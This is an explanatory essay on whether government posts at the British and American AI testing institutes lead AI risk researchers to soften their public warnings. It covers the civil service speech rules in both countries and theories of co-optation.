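# Whether government posts moderate the public positions of AI risk researchers

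## The appointees, their posts and what would count as moderation

Since 2023 the British and American governments have given posts to several AI risk researchers, whose published work or public statements treat catastrophe from advanced AI as a serious possibility. The catastrophe could be mass death or loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct AI systems that act against their interests. Most of the appointees joined one of two small government bodies that test AI models. Few people do this kind of research, and fewer still have a public following, so it matters for public debate whether a government post makes its holder say less, speak more mildly, or stop asking for AI development to slow down.

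The career of Paul Christiano, an American computer scientist who pioneered the now standard method of training chatbots on human ratings of their answers, shows why people ask whether government posts moderate researchers' public positions. In April 2023 he wrote in a blog post that he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. A year later he became head of AI safety at the US government's new AI institute, and while he worked there he largely stopped debating such numbers in public. In November 2026, after leaving government, he opened a lecture in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026).

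It is unclear whether the job kept him quiet. AI systems improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, and many people who never held a government post grew more alarmed over the same years. He may also have said a great deal to colleagues and ministers while saying little in public. To judge the job's effect, we need to know what these posts are and what would count as becoming more moderate in one.

### The two institutes

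The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a British government research organisation. It began in June 2023 as a taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute later that year, and replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025. According to *UK AI Security Institute established*, a notice from ADS, the trade body for British defence firms, the new name reflects a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. The institute's staff test leading AI models before and after release, brief policymakers and fund outside research. The AI Security Institute puts its budget at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. It is not a regulator, and companies give it access to unreleased models voluntarily. Perrigo reported in a profile for *TIME* that the testers mainly check whether a model could help somebody carry out a cyber,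 biological or chemical attack, but also run more speculative tests of whether a system could escape its designers' control. Loss of control is therefore part of the institute's official work. The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the UK government (2026) divided that department's functions among other departments. Computer Weekly reported that the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. Henry de Zoete, a long-time government adviser on AI, became its director in August, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

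The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration created it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said at the time that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). NIST (2025) described the center as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI and noted that companies submit their models voluntarily. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*). By November CAISI had become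 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the older name is still more familiar.

CAISI is smaller and much less stable than UK AISI. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. By then, CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Its last permanent director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and the head of NIST is standing in.

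The center's remit also affects what its staff are likely to talk about. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* commits the center to "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, but not loss of control. An official there who speaks only about the work will seldom have reason to mention an AI takeover. To outsiders, this could look like moderation even if nobody had asked the official to keep quiet.

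### Who the appointees are

Eight appointments supply most of the evidence.

- Paul Christiano joined the US institute in April 2024; NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), his staff page, dates from the 17th of that month. His task, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, was to design and run tests of the most advanced models for "capabilities of national security concern". He now heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he founded, and recently joined OpenAI's board, as Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, noted.
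- Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of UK AISI when it was still a taskforce. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* gives his terms as running from 12 June 2023 to 9 December 2025, and the AI Security Institute still named him as chair in mid-2026.
- David Krueger, then a machine learning academic at Cambridge, worked with the British taskforce in 2023 while it was planning its research.
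- Geoffrey Irving came to UK AISI in 2024 from Google DeepMind, having earlier worked at OpenAI. By mid-2026 he was its chief scientist.
- Jade Leung quit OpenAI, where she had led the governance team, in October 2023 to become UK AISI's chief technology officer. She is also the prime minister's AI adviser.
- Nitarshan Rajkumar helped to create UK AISI as a policy adviser in the technology department. He left the civil service in August 2024 after two years, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*.
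- David Dalrymple became a programme director in 2023 at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of ambitious research, where he set up a programme on AI safety.
- Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, was briefly the Commerce Department's choice to direct CAISI in April 2026.

Accounts of Burns's departure differ. Mitchell's sources said that the department changed its mind while he was still onboarding. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, which was then in open dispute with the Pentagon. MeriTalk, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that he had to leave once the White House realised where he had worked. In every version, he served too briefly for the job to have changed what he said, so his case can only be evidence about whom governments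 are willing to appoint.

The eight also differed in how outspoken they were before taking office, and an appointee who had said little about catastrophe would have little to moderate. Rajkumar became known for building institutions, and Burns for research on how to supervise models more capable than the people checking them.

### Kinds of post

A part-time adviser and a full-time official work under different rules about speaking in public and risk losing different things by speaking, so "working for the government" should not be treated as one condition.

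Career civil servants spend their working lives in government and serve whichever party is in power. Nate Burnikell, UK AISI's chief strategy officer, for example, has spent a decade in various departments. None of the eight appointees is much like this, though Rajkumar, who stayed for two years, comes closest.

Christiano, Leung and Irving are better described as fixed-term specialists, recruited from a company or laboratory for their expertise, who may well go back. Burns would have been another. They are officials while they serve. Technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) receive a civil service salary plus a "technical talent allowance", and some need security clearance. For one research post, a workstream lead, AISI made continued employment conditional on keeping that clearance. The pay is still lower than in industry (Perrigo reported that Leung took a big pay cut), which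 counts a little against the idea that people take these jobs for comfort.

An external chair such as Hogarth is less constrained. He does not run the institute day to day and can keep outside business interests, but he must declare them under a code of conduct for board members of public bodies. Part-time advisers are freer still, since they usually keep a university job and the platform that goes with it. Krueger's stint with the taskforce was roughly of this kind, as is Yoshua Bengio's seat on UK AISI's advisory board. Bengio is one of the founders of modern machine learning and a prominent voice on AI risk.

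Dalrymple's employer, ARIA, is a publicly funded, arm's-length agency, so ministers do not direct its daily work. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported that Clifford, the founding chair, resigned in September 2026 after an MP raised a conflict of interest over his new role at Anthropic. The difficulty arose from his second job, not from anything he had said about AI.

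These differences make the question easier to test. If appointees go quiet because of official rules, full-time specialists should go quieter than chairs and advisers. The rules cannot be the only cause if advisers go just as quiet.

### Warnings and calls for a pause

A warning is a claim about risk. The best-known example is the Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in May 2023. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger signed it, along with hundreds of other academics and executives. The word "should" means the statement is not purely a claim of fact, but it names no policy, which is presumably why the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it and continue developing AI.

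A call for a pause is a demand for a policy that would deliberately halt or greatly slow the development of the most capable AI systems. Two months before the Statement, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

Believing that AI poses a high risk of extinction and supporting a pause in its development do not have to go together. A researcher may think extinction quite likely and still oppose a pause because she expects the less careful developers to ignore it. Another may think the danger small but want a pause because he considers even a small chance of extinction bad enough to justify one. Governments also have reason to treat the two positions differently. A minister can welcome a warning and even use it to ask the Treasury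 for money, whereas an employee who calls for a pause is telling the public that the minister's policy is wrong.

### Four measures of moderation

Moderation here means that a person warns in public less often, less strongly or less specifically, or drops a policy demand. Each of these changes can happen without the others.

Volume is how often the person speaks or writes publicly about catastrophe. Strength of wording falls if they stop saying "extinction" and say something like "serious security risks" instead, which can happen even if they give more interviews than before. The policy demand is what they want done, and it can weaken by degrees, from a pause to compulsory testing to voluntary testing.

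The numerical estimate is easy to misread, though it looks like the easiest of the four to compare. Two estimates are comparable only if they are about the same event over the same period. Christiano's 22% was his estimate of the chance of an AI takeover at any date. In November 2026 he put the risk for the next year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). A 10% risk in each of three years would come to about 27% (one minus 0.9 cubed), which is already more than his old figure for all time, so the lower number does not show that he had become less worried. The one-in-three figure in Patel's interview from the same month is the chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, not the chance that it would do so.

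Different measures of moderation can give different results for the same person. Suppose that Anna, an invented researcher, has said in public three or four times a year that she sees a 15% chance of losing control of AI by 2040, and each time has called for a pause. She then takes a job testing models for the government. She still believes 15% and tells her director so, but she stops saying it in public. Her public statements have dropped to zero, though her estimate has not changed. There is no new public figure or wording to compare with the old, and her demand for a pause has lapsed without her withdrawing it.

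Anna has moderated her public position without changing her beliefs. She has not come round to the government's view, but the public has lost one of the people who used to give it an estimate of 15%.

If Anna had instead cut her public estimate to 5% after a year of testing models, the published figure alone would not show whether the institution had influenced her or she had learned something from the test results.

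Whether an appointee counts as having moderated also depends on the comparison. If Anna had kept publishing her estimate of 15% while researchers without government posts raised theirs to 30%, she would have moderated relative to them but not relative to her own earlier position.

There are three possible explanations for any moderation, and more than one could be true of the same person. The co-optation view is that institutions absorb their critics and so reduce the threat those critics pose, whether or not anybody planned it. The influence view is that appointees willingly give up their public voice because they expect to achieve more from inside government. The selection view is that the posts change very little, because governments choose people who were already moderate.

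## What the rules allow a serving official to say

Researchers who take government posts may say less in public partly because the rules of the job require it. British rules bar civil servants from commenting on many policy questions and require them to ask permission before saying much else about their work. American rules mostly restrict payment, the use of a job title and the release of inside information, so American officials are much freer to voice personal opinions. Three statements an appointee might want to make in public illustrate the difference: "I put the risk of AI takeover at 15%", "the government should seek a pause", and "the model we tested last week could do X".

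### British civil servants

British civil servants must carry out their duties with objectivity and impartiality under the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, and the *Civil Service code* makes this part of their contract. They have to serve whichever party governs, and behave so that a later government of another party could trust them too. They may not disclose official information without authority, during or after their service. They also need a minister's authorisation for any contact with the media, a requirement the government added in 2015, according to the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Officials who object to an instruction can complain internally and then to an independent commission. If that fails and they still cannot carry out the instruction, they have to resign.

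The more detailed rules are in the Civil Service Management Code, which the UK government (2015) issues to departments as a framework for their own staff rules. Civil servants must get approval before making any public statement that draws on experience gained in the job, including in articles, broadcasts and talks. A minister can give standing permission to a block of posts or an area of work, so staff at a research institute need not ask about every conference talk. When civil servants do comment, they must "express comment with moderation". They must not comment on controversies that involve their own ministers' responsibilities.

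A British appointee who stops saying "extinction" and starts saying "serious risk" may simply be doing what the contract requires, so the change is weak evidence of co-optation.

The restrictions also depend on grade. Senior civil servants, and those just below them, may not take part in national political activity, which under the Management Code includes speaking or writing publicly on "matters of national political controversy". More junior office staff can ask for permission, and departments should normally grant it unless the post is sensitive. Sensitive posts include those that involve advising ministers closely or dealing with foreign governments, and quite a few jobs at UK AISI seem to fit. Civil servants acting in their official capacity also may not answer surveys that ask for opinions on policy, even anonymously. An official who used to support a pause in AI development when answering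 surveys of AI researchers would therefore have to stop, or answer strictly as a private person.

The rules also apply outside the office. The UK government's *Social media guidance for civil servants* tells officials to avoid commenting on politically controversial issues altogether, and the Civil Service Code applies equally on personal and official phones.

Departments vary in how strictly they apply these rules. In 2025 the Cabinet Office issued internal guidance that stopped senior officials from speaking at certain events. *Think tank welcomes 'relaxation' of rules on civil servants speaking in public* (Markson, 2025) reported that Hannah White, the director of the Institute for Government, complained in July of a "chilling effect". By then the cabinet secretary had confirmed that scientific and medical experts could continue their public and media work, and that officials could still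 speak to audiences from the sectors they deal with. In October a minister restated that officials could engage with their sectors, but added that events where journalists were likely to be present might need further approval. This leaves a UK AISI scientist fairly free to present research at a conference, but much less free to tell a reporter what should be done in response to it.

The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for a current or former official to disclose, without lawful authority, information about matters such as defence, security or international relations if the disclosure is damaging. The terms are stricter for members of the intelligence services. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The Act covers information that officials obtained through their position, so it does not cover an estimate of the chance of an AI takeover that a researcher worked out from published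 research before joining the government.

Under the Business Appointment Rules in the 2015 text of the Management Code, senior civil servants may need approval for new jobs for two years after leaving, and more junior staff normally for one. The department can impose a waiting period or forbid them to lobby the government for their new employer. The rules do not stop a former official from writing an article in favour of a pause immediately after leaving, provided it discloses no official information. An article that draws on experience inside government is less clearly allowed, and anyone planning a memoir must ask permission before agreeing to publish it. These rules therefore do not explain why a former official would remain silent on the general question of AI risk.

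British officials have a right to free expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, but governments may restrict it proportionately. In *Ahmed v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights upheld limits on the political activities of senior local government officers, accepting political neutrality as a legitimate reason.

### American federal employees

The main ethics rule on outside speech is mostly about money. Section 2635.807 of the federal ethics regulations (eCFR, *Teaching, speaking, and writing*) bars employees from accepting outside payment for speech or writing that relates to their official duties. A talk relates to their duties if, for example, it deals in significant part with work assigned to them in the past year or with a current policy of their agency. In one of the regulation's examples, a cancer scientist at the National Institutes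 of Health may earn royalties from a general textbook on cancer treatment but not from a book about the research done in that job. By the same reasoning, a CAISI tester could sell a textbook on machine learning but not a book about CAISI's tests. The rule would not stop either employee from giving the restricted book away.

Job titles are more of a problem for a well-known appointee. Employees who speak privately may let an organiser mention their government position only as one of several biographical details, with no more prominence than the others. In a scientific journal they may use the title if they add a disclaimer. A headline such as "US AI safety chief sees 15% chance of takeover" does what the rule is meant to prevent, and the official has little control over headlines. An official could reasonably decide it was easier not to give the number. Some agencies also ask to see certain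 speeches and articles beforehand.

Even rules about money can affect criticism. William Sanjour, an analyst at the Environmental Protection Agency who publicly criticised its hazardous waste policies, challenged a rule that stopped employees from accepting travel expenses for unofficial talks related to their work. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1995, partly because agencies could approve expenses for talks they liked. The government's ethics office later changed the regulation, and most employees can now accept those expenses (Federal Register, 2000).

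The Hatch Act, the main statute on the political activities of federal employees, covers activity aimed at the success or failure of a party, a partisan group or a candidate for partisan office. A CAISI employee may not campaign for a candidate at work or use official authority to affect an election. The Act lets employees express opinions on political subjects, including the opinion that the government should seek a pause. It becomes relevant if an employee adds, while on duty, that people should vote for a particular candidate who agrees.

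The First Amendment limits how far these rules can restrict what public employees say. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled for a teacher whose school board had dismissed him over a letter to a newspaper about school funding. It told judges to weigh an employee's interest in speaking as a citizen on matters of public concern against the employer's interest in running an efficient service. In *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (NTEU, 1995), the court struck down a ban on fees for speeches and articles as it applied to most of the federal workforce. It held that a rule that deters a large class of people before they speak needs a stronger justification than the punishment of one person for one remark.

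In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled against a prosecutor who said that his superiors had retaliated against him for a memo questioning a search warrant. The court held that when public employees speak as part of their official duties, they are not speaking as citizens, and the First Amendment does not protect them from discipline for what they say.

For an appointee, a judge would start with *Garcetti* and ask whether speaking was part of the job. If the head of AI safety gives a 15% chance of AI takeover in an official briefing, the government can control the statement or punish him for it. If he gives the same number on a friend's podcast on a Saturday, the court moves on to the *Pickering* balance. AI takeover is a matter of public concern, which favors him, but courts give the government more room with senior staff who make policy. The protection also only lets him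 sue after the harm is done, which may not reassure a specialist on a two-year appointment.

### Advisers, chairs and arm's-length staff

The UK's Business Appointment Rules and the government's *Declaration and management of outside interests* both explicitly cover civil servants on fixed-term contracts, so Irving, a full-time specialist, has much the same duties as a career official. Arm's-length public bodies are expected to have their own procedures for outside interests. ARIA's staff, including Dalrymple, are not civil servants and follow ARIA's policies instead.

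Special advisers, whom ministers appoint personally to give political help, are also civil servants, but the duties of objectivity and impartiality do not apply to them. Not everyone with "adviser" in their job title is a special adviser.

Under the government's code of conduct for board members of public bodies, an external chair should be politically impartial in their public role and should not make political statements on matters directly related to the body's work. Hogarth could therefore talk about the risks of AI more freely than his staff, but a public demand that ministers seek a pause would have been awkward. An academic who only sits on an advisory panel usually has to protect confidential information but can otherwise keep publishing. Krueger's stint with the taskforce and Bengio's seat on the advisory board are closer to this, though the details would depend on their letters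 of appointment.

In the United States the equivalent category is the special Government employee, an expert who serves for no more than 130 days in a year. These employees face lighter limits on outside pay. In one example in the federal rule, a marine biologist who helps the National Science Foundation plan grants for coral reef research may still accept fees for lectures on coral reefs, but not for an article about the grant programme itself. The Hatch Act binds such advisers only while they are on government business, but any secrecy agreement they have signed applies at all times.

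### The three sentences

The table gives the likely result for each sentence, assuming that the speaker has not asked for permission.

| Sentence | Full-time official at UK AISI | Full-time official at CAISI | Part-time outside adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I put the risk of AI takeover at 15%" | Usually needs clearance | Allowed in a personal capacity | Allowed |
| "The government should seek a pause" | Barred while a pause is a live controversy for ministers | Allowed in a personal capacity, at some risk to the job | Usually allowed, but awkward for a British chair |
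| "The model we tested last week could do X" | Barred until the institute approves release | Barred if the result is not public | Barred if learned in confidence |

The first British entry is the most debatable. The risk estimate is neither official information nor a demand on ministers, and an appointee who published it before joining could argue that repeating it uses nothing learned in the job. But a UK AISI scientist who gives an estimate in 2026 will find it hard to show that two years of testing models did not influence it. If a journalist is asking, the scientist needs a minister's authorisation anyway. The safest course is to point to the old blog post and decline to update the estimate.

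The two countries differ most on the second sentence. British officials of any grade are barred from saying it, however accurate or polite they are, because it comments on a controversy within ministers' own responsibilities. No ethics rule stops an American official from saying it in their free time, unpaid and without using their title to add authority. Superiors may still decide to reduce the American's influence or remove them from the job, and a court might have to judge whether that decision was lawful.

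The two countries again have similar rules for the third sentence. Both governments treat an unpublished test result as information that the institution holds, often under a promise to the company that supplied the model. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for a federal employee to reveal a company's confidential business information without legal authority. Whistleblowing laws in both countries protect some disclosures of serious danger, but they do not give officials a general licence to publish secret material.

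An institution can release evaluation results itself. UK AISI published its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Staff could then discuss the published finding without revealing anything new.

### Classified facts and unpublished tests

Classification rules separately limit what information officials can disclose. In the United States an official can classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it, if it falls into a listed category such as intelligence methods or the vulnerabilities of important systems, and if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. A general opinion about AI does not meet those conditions, even if the person holding it has a clearance.

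People with access to the most sensitive intelligence also sign an agreement to submit relevant writing for review before they publish it, and the duty continues after they leave. The Supreme Court enforced a similar agreement in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The court let the government take his profits because he had skipped the review, even though the government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information. Ordinary clearances do not carry such a broad duty of review, so whether a particular CAISI official has one depends on what he or she has signed.

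An official's stated opinion can still hint at classified information. Suppose Anna, the invented researcher with a 15% estimate, sees a classified test result on Monday and tells an interviewer on Friday that she is now at 40%. She has revealed no fact, but a competent listener will guess that something went badly in a test. To avoid this, a careful official might never change her public number, or never give one, even though classification does not cover her opinion.

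The American government has recently moved more of this work out of public view. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The NSA's director decides when to share those assessments with developers and researchers (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House after reports that it had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. He noted that the center's published work had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

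The reports of an instruction all go back to a *Wall Street Journal* story that relied on unnamed sources. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story as saying that administration officials told the center to pause public reports on models while they put the June order into effect. There is stronger evidence that the center did stop, and Congress began asking why in August, according to ABC News. The center's findings about particular models stay inside the government, but it still publishes on how to test models. On 24 November it released a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment.

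The administration has also been reluctant to publish its rules for testing. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models in August but did not release it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later refused to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. This removes a CAISI official's easiest lawful way to warn the public, which is to cite a result the agency has already published. None of this applied when Christiano joined in 2024, so it cannot explain what he said or didn't say in his first years there.

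### Foreign governments and companies

Officials who work with other countries have reasons for caution that no speech code spells out. A joint declaration is a compromise over wording, and an official who helped to negotiate it can undo some of that work by saying publicly that the danger is much worse than the text states. Such declarations can still contain strong language. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union agreed at the British AI summit in 2023, refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm". But participating officials tend not to go further than the agreed wording. The Official Secrets Act sets a stricter limit, under which a disclosure can be damaging simply because a foreign government supplied the information in confidence.

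UK AISI also needs the goodwill of foreign firms, most of them American, because companies share their models with it voluntarily. In September 2026 the White House asked the firms to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and the institute regained access only after 17 days, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The next month, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

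An official in that position also has to consider how AI companies will react. If UK AISI's chief scientist called for a halt to training frontier models, the companies could respond by sending the institute fewer models, and it would know less about the danger he was warning about. That would be a real loss, though nobody knows how large. But companies also benefit from a respected tester's approval, and a strong warning backed by evidence might make them more anxious to be seen cooperating.

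### When the government changes its mind

Impartiality requires officials to keep to the government's current position on AI, which in Britain changed a good deal during 2026.

In the first half of the year Liz Kendall, then technology secretary and the minister responsible for UK AISI, rejected a pause in AI development. *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI*, a response from the campaign group PauseAI, quotes her as saying that a pause would leave AI to be "exploited by other nations to their advantage and our disadvantage". PauseAI objected that it wanted an international agreement and had never asked Britain to stop alone. The objection seems fair, since Kendall's argument is much stronger against a unilateral pause. But a UK AISI official could not have made it publicly, because that would have meant correcting the responsible minister on a live controversy.

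Andy Burnham became prime minister in July (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). Shortly beforehand, Manthorpe had found in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham and his team did not regard AI as a priority in itself. By September he was planning to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to broker a global AI agreement, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), did not propose a pause but proposed four guardrails for an international agreement, including the ability to step in when AI goes wrong and independent checks on developers.

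That afternoon UK AISI published its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which warned him about the growing risks. The institute warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The letter's two signatories, the institute's directors, are civil servants under all the restrictions described above. They could issue a stark public warning because Burnham had asked them to publish it.

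The rules do not always push officials towards reassurance. A UK AISI official who told a newspaper in May that humans might soon lose control of AI would have gone further than ministers had, but by December the prime minister had said the same thing. If an appointee's warnings are stronger now than in 2024, that may reflect only a change in what the government was willing to hear in public. Throughout this period, officials still could not say that the government should seek a pause.

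### Silence beyond what the rules require

People are often more cautious than a rule requires, particularly when it is vague and their employer interprets it. White complained that the 2025 guidance discouraged civil servants from engaging with people outside government. She and a colleague, Alex Thomas, welcomed the October clarification but thought that parts of government were still too defensive. Their example, which Markson reported, was a conference at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. The Ministry of Defence had insisted on restrictions there that left military officers and civil servants working out who was speaking on the record and when they could take questions.

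Officials can also remain cautious after they leave their posts. The two former officials who described CAISI's informal reporting line to the White House spoke to the Associated Press only anonymously because they wanted to protect current staff from repercussions, according to ABC News.

These are anecdotes, and the Institute for Government was campaigning against the guidance, so they cannot show how common such caution is. It would also be hard to detect, because an appointee at UK AISI or CAISI who never asks for permission leaves no refused request or deleted paragraph. An outsider will struggle to tell whether that person was afraid to speak or had decided it was not worth it.

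## The case that government posts co-opt critics

People who think that government posts co-opt critics expect appointees to be more cautious than the rules require. In their view, an appointee gains access to powerful people, fears losing it, and holds back even on subjects that no rule covers, without anyone having to tell her to. The argument is much older than the AI institutes. Its main sources are a sociologist's study of an American dam-building agency and a former White House official's account of how the United States got into the Vietnam War.

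### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley Authority

In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick defined co-optation as the process by which an organisation absorbs new people into its leadership or policy-making as a means of "averting threats to its stability or existence". According to *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021), a chapter on Selznick's influence, Selznick's book got later scholars interested in how interest groups struggle for power inside organisations.

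His case was the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which the federal government set up in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and develop a poor part of the South. The region's agricultural colleges and the farm lobby allied with them were strong enough to make trouble for the TVA. The agency's leaders handed them much of its farm programme, and they defended the agency in return.

In the study that made the term "co-optation" famous, the outsiders changed the institution at least as much as it changed them. Selznick found that the TVA made large concessions to the farm lobby. It gave up much of its plan to keep the land around its reservoirs in public ownership, and took the lobby's side against other federal agencies that were trying to help poorer farmers.

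Selznick also described a weaker bargain, which he called formal co-optation. The organisation gives outsiders visible positions and some administrative work, which makes it look legitimate, but it keeps control of decisions. The AI appointments seem closer to this kind, because AI risk researchers had no equivalent of the farm lobby behind them in 2023, and the institutes they joined can test a model but cannot stop a company from releasing it.

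It is less clear that the researchers posed a threat, which Selznick's definition requires. The British government was keen to lead on AI safety in 2023, and a few worried academics could not have threatened its survival. At most, they could have embarrassed ministers by criticizing the government from outside for doing too little.

### The effectiveness trap

Selznick wrote about organisations, but the best-known account of how individual officials go quiet is James C. Thomson's *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), an essay in *The Atlantic*. Thomson had been a special assistant at the State Department and then spent two years on the National Security Council staff, according to the Overseas Press Club of America, which gave the essay an award. He had doubted the war while in government and wanted to explain why people like him had made so little difference.

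His central idea was the effectiveness trap, an insider's habit of staying silent now to keep influence for later. Suppose Anna, the invented researcher who wants a pause, has been at her government institute for a year and the minister's advisers are asking for her opinion. Thomson thought this sort of standing, a mixture of training, style and connections, was an official's most important asset. Anna could easily lose it, because her colleagues would only have to decide that she was no longer worth listening to. The most ominous complaint Thomson could imagine about an official was "I'm afraid Charlie's beginning to lose his effectiveness."

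Suppose the minister is about to reject a pause, and a bill on compulsory testing is due next month. Anna says nothing about the pause so that he will listen to her about the bill. That may well be the right decision. But the bill is followed by a summit and then a budget, and each time she has more standing to lose. Thomson found the temptation "to live to fight another day" overwhelming, and he saw rich and famous officials give in to it even when their place in history was already secure. The government also gains from Anna's presence, because when campaigners accuse the minister of ignoring the risk of extinction, he can reply that one of the best-known people worried about it works for him.

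Thomson's officials kept quiet inside the government as well as outside it. This matters because people usually defend an appointee's public silence by saying that she speaks frankly in private. If Thomson was right, the fear that keeps her from giving an interview also makes her milder in the minister's office, so neither the public nor the government hears her frank views.

He described a different effect on officials who did speak up, which he called the "domestication of dissenters". When George Ball, the Undersecretary of State, began to doubt the war, his colleagues made him their in-house devil's advocate and periodically asked him for the case against escalation. Ball presumably felt he had fought for what was right, and the others felt they had given him a fair hearing, but the escalation continued. President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, with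 "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he had rather enjoyed being called his own boss's "favorite dove". None of this required cynicism, because the dissenters wanted to stay and their colleagues wanted a clear conscience.

The White House also assigned its doubters to public relations, because they seemed best suited to calm other doubters. One of Thomson's colleagues spent three quarters of his working days drafting replies to prominent critics and meeting delegations of Quakers, clergymen and housewives. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and was overruled when he asked for a question mark at the end of the title.

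The economist Albert Hirschman took up Thomson's account in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about why people unhappy with an organisation leave it or stay and complain. He argued that an official dissenter loses power because everyone knows in advance what he will say and can discount it. The dissenter also has to behave as a member of the team, so he gives up his strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest.

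Hirschman also argued that when an organisation can do great harm, its members may feel more obliged to stay as things get worse, because they believe they are preventing something even worse. This applies rather well to AI. If Anna's estimate rises from 15% to 40%, her place in the institute will seem more valuable to her, so she could become quieter to avoid risking it.

This account relies heavily on one participant's recollections, and Thomson was careful not to overstate what they proved. He allowed that the war might have escalated faster if Ball had kept silent or left sooner. He also described how the government replaced pessimistic experts on Vietnam with loyal "can-do guys", which is selection rather than co-optation. Thomson himself escaped the trap fairly soon, leaving government in 1966 and attacking the policy in a national magazine less than two years later.

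The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Ball opposed the central policy of the government he served. A researcher at UK AISI is paid to look for the dangers that worry her, so she can do a lot of what she joined to do without opposing anyone. The comparison is closest for an appointee who wants a pause in AI development, because she disagrees with her ministers.

### The argument applied to AI

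In 2023 some people who wanted AI development to stop began to complain that others who privately agreed with them would not say so. Connor Leahy and Gabe, of the London AI company Conjecture, said they had discussed pauses with AI safety researchers, investors and politicians, too many of whom reasoned the same way. These people would have liked progress towards human-level AI to stop but thought this infeasible, so they argued for something more modest. They feared that nobody would take them seriously on the modest proposal if they admitted what they really wanted, so they were "tactical" in what they said, while avoiding outright lies.

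People outside government can fall into the effectiveness trap too. If researchers, investors and campaigners also soften their demands to seem reasonable, an appointee might have done the same had she stayed at her university. To show that the post made a difference, we would need to find that appointees softened more than similar people outside government.

The same year, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, and OliviaJ discussed a Conjecture post in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue published on the forum. The post accused many people in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend) of lying. OliviaJ did not accept everything in Conjecture's campaign but agreed that people working on AI governance were "systematically misleading people about how worried we are".

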